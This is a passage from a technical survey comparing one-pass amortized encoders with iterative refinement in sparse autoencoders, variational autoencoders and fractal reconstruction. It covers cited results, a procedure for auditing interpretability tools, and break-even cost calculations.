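Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, 2018) trained an encoder specifically to produce good starting points for gradient steps. For each training example, the encoder predicts a bell curve for each hidden number, and gradient steps then improve these curves. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to lower the loss after the last step. This requires working out how the encoder's first answer affects the final one through all the steps, so training takes a lot of computation.

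They tested the method on synthetic sequences with a fixed, known decoder, so that only the quality of inference could differ:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 |
| 20 steps from the encoder's answer | 20.13 |
| Estimated minimum | 19.63 |

Refinement removed about three-quarters of the encoder's excess loss, while the same number of steps from a random start did worse than the encoder alone.

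Refinement may help much less when it is added only at query time than when the model is also trained with it. On Yahoo questions, 40 steps of optimization improved an ordinary variational autoencoder's perplexity (lower is better) from 62.7 to 62.3. The model trained with 20 refinement steps reached 60.4, mostly because its decoder had learned to work with refined answers. Running more steps at test time than in training brought no further improvement. Researchers could train an SAE's dictionary in the same way.

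In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) also learned the update step, by training a network that takes the current answer and the gradient of the loss and outputs a new answer. An ordinary encoder is roughly equivalent to one such update. On handwritten digits, the learned updates reached better answers than conventional optimizers, and reached them faster. They also remained stable for hundreds of steps, although training had used only 16. On news articles, perplexity was 285, compared with 323 for a one-pass encoder.

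Mittal and colleagues extended learned refinement to many kinds of task, using a new batch of examples at each step. One network, trained on handwritten digits, classified pictures of clothing with an error of 31.9% after one step and 24.2% after ten. More steps didn't always help. When a network had to infer the causal order of 20 variables that affected each other in unfamiliar ways, its error was 0.51 after one step, 0.33 after five and 0.61 after ten. This network does not use a loss at query time, so a user would have had no signal to stop at five.

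### Replacing an SAE's encoder with a solver

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a solver similar to the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier, to find the coefficients for each activation. Gradient pursuit also did better than a hybrid method in which the encoder picked the features and an optimizer set their strengths, so it apparently chose better features too.

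*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also from DeepMind, uses the same solver, gradient pursuit, to estimate how much better an encoder could be with a given dictionary. It treats the solver's score as a practical upper bound for encoders, although the solver doesn't always find the best answer.

The first tests used a small one-layer model, and the gains on a larger one were modest. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested gradient pursuit, a stronger solver than the encoder, on SAEs for a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. With the same number of active features as the encoder, gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. It hardly changed the part of the error that no linear function of the activation can predict.

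A solver can also save training time. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), the dictionary consists of activations taken from the model, and matching pursuit breaks down each new activation into a few of them. Building such a dictionary for GPT-2 takes minutes, while training an SAE takes hours. This made it practical to build dictionaries for models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. When ITDA's reconstructions replaced the original activations, Pythia models' predictions got worse by about as much as with an SAE, or slightly more. Gemma-2's predictions got substantially worse than with an SAE.

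### A few steps of sparse coding

Two 2026 studies outside interpretability give a more detailed picture of what refinement can do. Fujita (2026), in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference*, used two layers of sparse codes for images, in which the second layer encodes the coefficients of the first. A LISTA-style encoder gives the first answer, and ISTA-style steps refine it. These are the results on pictures of clothing:

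| Encoder stages | Refinement steps | Loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.499 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.479 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.457 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.449 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.474 | 0.129 |

The one-stage encoder alone took about 0.03 milliseconds, and solvers with 100 steps took several milliseconds. Refinement beat the encoder alone on all three main datasets, and most of the improvement came in the first few steps. Going from one step to seven lowered the loss by only another 1% and took more than four times as long.

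Adding encoder stages was not a reliable substitute for refinement. Unlike the refinement steps, the extra stages never compare the reconstruction with the image. However, Fujita trained a separate dictionary for each setting, so these differences don't come from inference alone.

### Good and bad starting points for fractals

Yamaguti (2026), in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*, studied fractals, each defined by a few maps that shrink, rotate and shift the plane. Recovering the maps from a picture is hard, although drawing the fractal from them is easy. A network predicts the maps in one pass. Refinement then adjusts the maps in steps, redrawing the fractal after each one, to reduce the difference from the original picture.

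The table gives the average distance between the points of the recovered and original fractals. The search uses the same loss and number of steps as refinement, but it keeps the best of four random starts.

| Test fractals | One pass | Refinement | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data, 30 steps | 0.0546 | 0.0259 | 0.0766 |
| Maps centred over a wider area, 30 steps | 0.0996 | 0.0481 | 0.0950 |
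| Maps that shrink the plane less, 30 steps | 0.1271 | 0.0466 | 0.0476 |
| External benchmark, 100 steps | 0.0590 | 0.0207 | 0.0264 |

The network's answer was usually a good starting point for refinement, even under distribution shift. Its advantage over a random start disappeared for maps that shrink the plane less, which produce differently shaped fractals. With twice the time, the random-start search reached 0.0349 on these maps and overtook refinement.

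On the external benchmark, an older search method fitted 62 of the 101 fractals more closely than 1,000 steps of refinement did. The search took about an hour per image and refinement about 10 minutes. The search had a lower median error, at 0.0178 against 0.0197, but it did badly on a minority of fractals, so the average errors were close, at 0.0210 for the search and 0.0201 for refinement.

In one test, on pictures with none of the smoothing used in training, the network's answer was a worse starting point than random ones. Refining it left an error of 0.1166, while the random-start search reached 0.0716. The fractals were no harder, but the network did worse on the sharper pictures. For pictures with half the usual smoothing, blurring them first reduced the error after refinement from 0.0756 to 0.0306.

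Yamaguti also compared two ways to train the network. Training it to reproduce the picture gave a lower one-pass error (0.0340) than training it to match the known maps (0.0546). After 100 refinement steps, the first network had the higher error (0.0299, against 0.0201 for the second). Both networks' answers moved about equally far during refinement, but the first network's ended in poorer local minima. People who plan to refine a tool's answers should therefore compare training methods after refinement.

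### When refinement cannot help

Refinement can't add a direction that the dictionary lacks, so FISTA recovered only part of the lost performance in the earlier tests on new combinations, even when it started from the encoder's answer.

Refinement can also move towards a wrong answer if that answer has a lower loss. Yamaguti found that this can happen when refinement draws fractals with different settings from those that produced the picture. Even with the right settings, a better picture didn't mean more accurate maps. The first 30 steps halved the distance between the fractals but reduced the error in the maps only from 0.405 to 0.395. After 1,000 steps, the maps' error had risen to about 0.453. Interpretability researchers want to know which features a model uses, and a good reconstruction may not reveal them. A search for better NLA descriptions carries the same risk.

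An auditor cannot calculate a loss for an activation oracle's answer to a free-form question. The auditor can ask the oracle several times, but consistent answers may all contain the same mistake.

### An audit of the gap

For tools that do have a loss, testers can measure the gap on a sample of queries before relying on the tool:

1. Divide the queries into groups, such as common features, fairly rare ones, very rare ones, new combinations and new kinds of feature. Sample the same number from each group.
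2. Run a strong solver on every sampled query from several starts, including the one-pass answer, and keep the lowest loss.
3. Subtract that loss from the one-pass loss. Report the largest gaps in each group as well as the average.
4. Choose a loss above which the tool will send a query to the solver in normal use.

Testers can create new combinations of features by withholding known pairs from the tool's training data. Fine-tuned models with known secrets can provide queries of a new kind, at least for tools that have a loss. If different starting points lead to very different losses, the solver needs more steps or a better method. Sparse coding with a fixed dictionary and the usual penalty has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so one starting point is enough if the solver runs long enough.

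A random sample of 59 queries per group is enough for a rough check of the worst cases. The chance that all 59 miss the worst 5% of the group is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Testers can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the group has a measured gap above the largest in the sample. The true gaps may be larger than the measured ones if the solver is weak.

A high loss doesn't always mean a large gap. If the solver lowers a query's loss from 0.50 to 0.10, the encoder caused most of the loss. If the solver only lowers it to 0.48, the dictionary probably lacks a direction, or the solver is weak. The loss can also be low when the encoder has missed a rare, weak feature, so it makes sense to send some randomly chosen low-loss queries to the solver too.

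### Does the tool read its input?

A network can score well on average while ignoring its input. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (Deep, 2026) describes this problem in an early version of a network that estimates the uncertainty of a statistic. All training examples from the same data source had the same target, so the network memorized the targets. Its scores looked excellent, but its predictions stayed the same when random noise or zeros replaced the data.

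In the redesigned version, every training example has its own randomly drawn target. Deep also checks whether the network predicts wider intervals for datasets with more uncertainty. The correlation between predicted and true widths was 0.95 to 1.00, whereas a network that ignores its input would have a correlation of zero.

The same test is easy to run on a verbalizer. An auditor asks one question several times, first with the real activation, then with random noise of the same length, and then with an activation from an unrelated text. The unrelated text is useful because a verbalizer's answer might change with noise only because noise is unlike a real activation. If the answers don't change, they come from the verbalizer's training data or from the question. Ordinary accuracy can miss this. If 90% of test activations lack a feature, a verbalizer that always answers "no" is 90% accurate.

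A tool can pass the test and still be inaccurate. On data whose upper limit behaved differently from anything in training, one of Deep's redesigned networks gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 5% to 10% of the time. Deep describes detecting such inputs as an open problem.

### When the tool pays for itself

The number of queries a tool must answer to recover its training time is

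break-even = training time / (search time per query − one-pass time per query)

Suppose training takes 10 GPU-hours (36,000 seconds), a search takes 60 seconds and one pass takes 1 second on the same GPU. (The query times are only illustrative.) Each query saves 59 seconds, so after about 610 queries the tool has saved as much GPU time as its training took.

Checks raise the break-even point. If 5% of queries also go to the solver, the average query takes 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 seconds, and the tool breaks even after about 640 queries. An audit of five groups, with 59 queries per group and four solver runs per query, takes another 70,800 seconds, or nearly 20 GPU-hours, which is about twice the training time. With both the solver checks and the audit, the tool breaks even after about 1,900 queries.

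The break-even point also depends on whether the queries can be batched. Yamaguti's 1,000-step refinement took 590 seconds for a single image but 41 seconds per image in a large batch, about 14 times less. If batching sped up both the search and the one-pass tool by that factor, the original break-even point of 610 would rise to about 8,500. An auditor who chooses each question after seeing the last answer can't batch them, so a one-pass tool saves more time per question. But if the tool works for only one model and the audit involves only a few hundred questions, it may never save as much time as it took to train.
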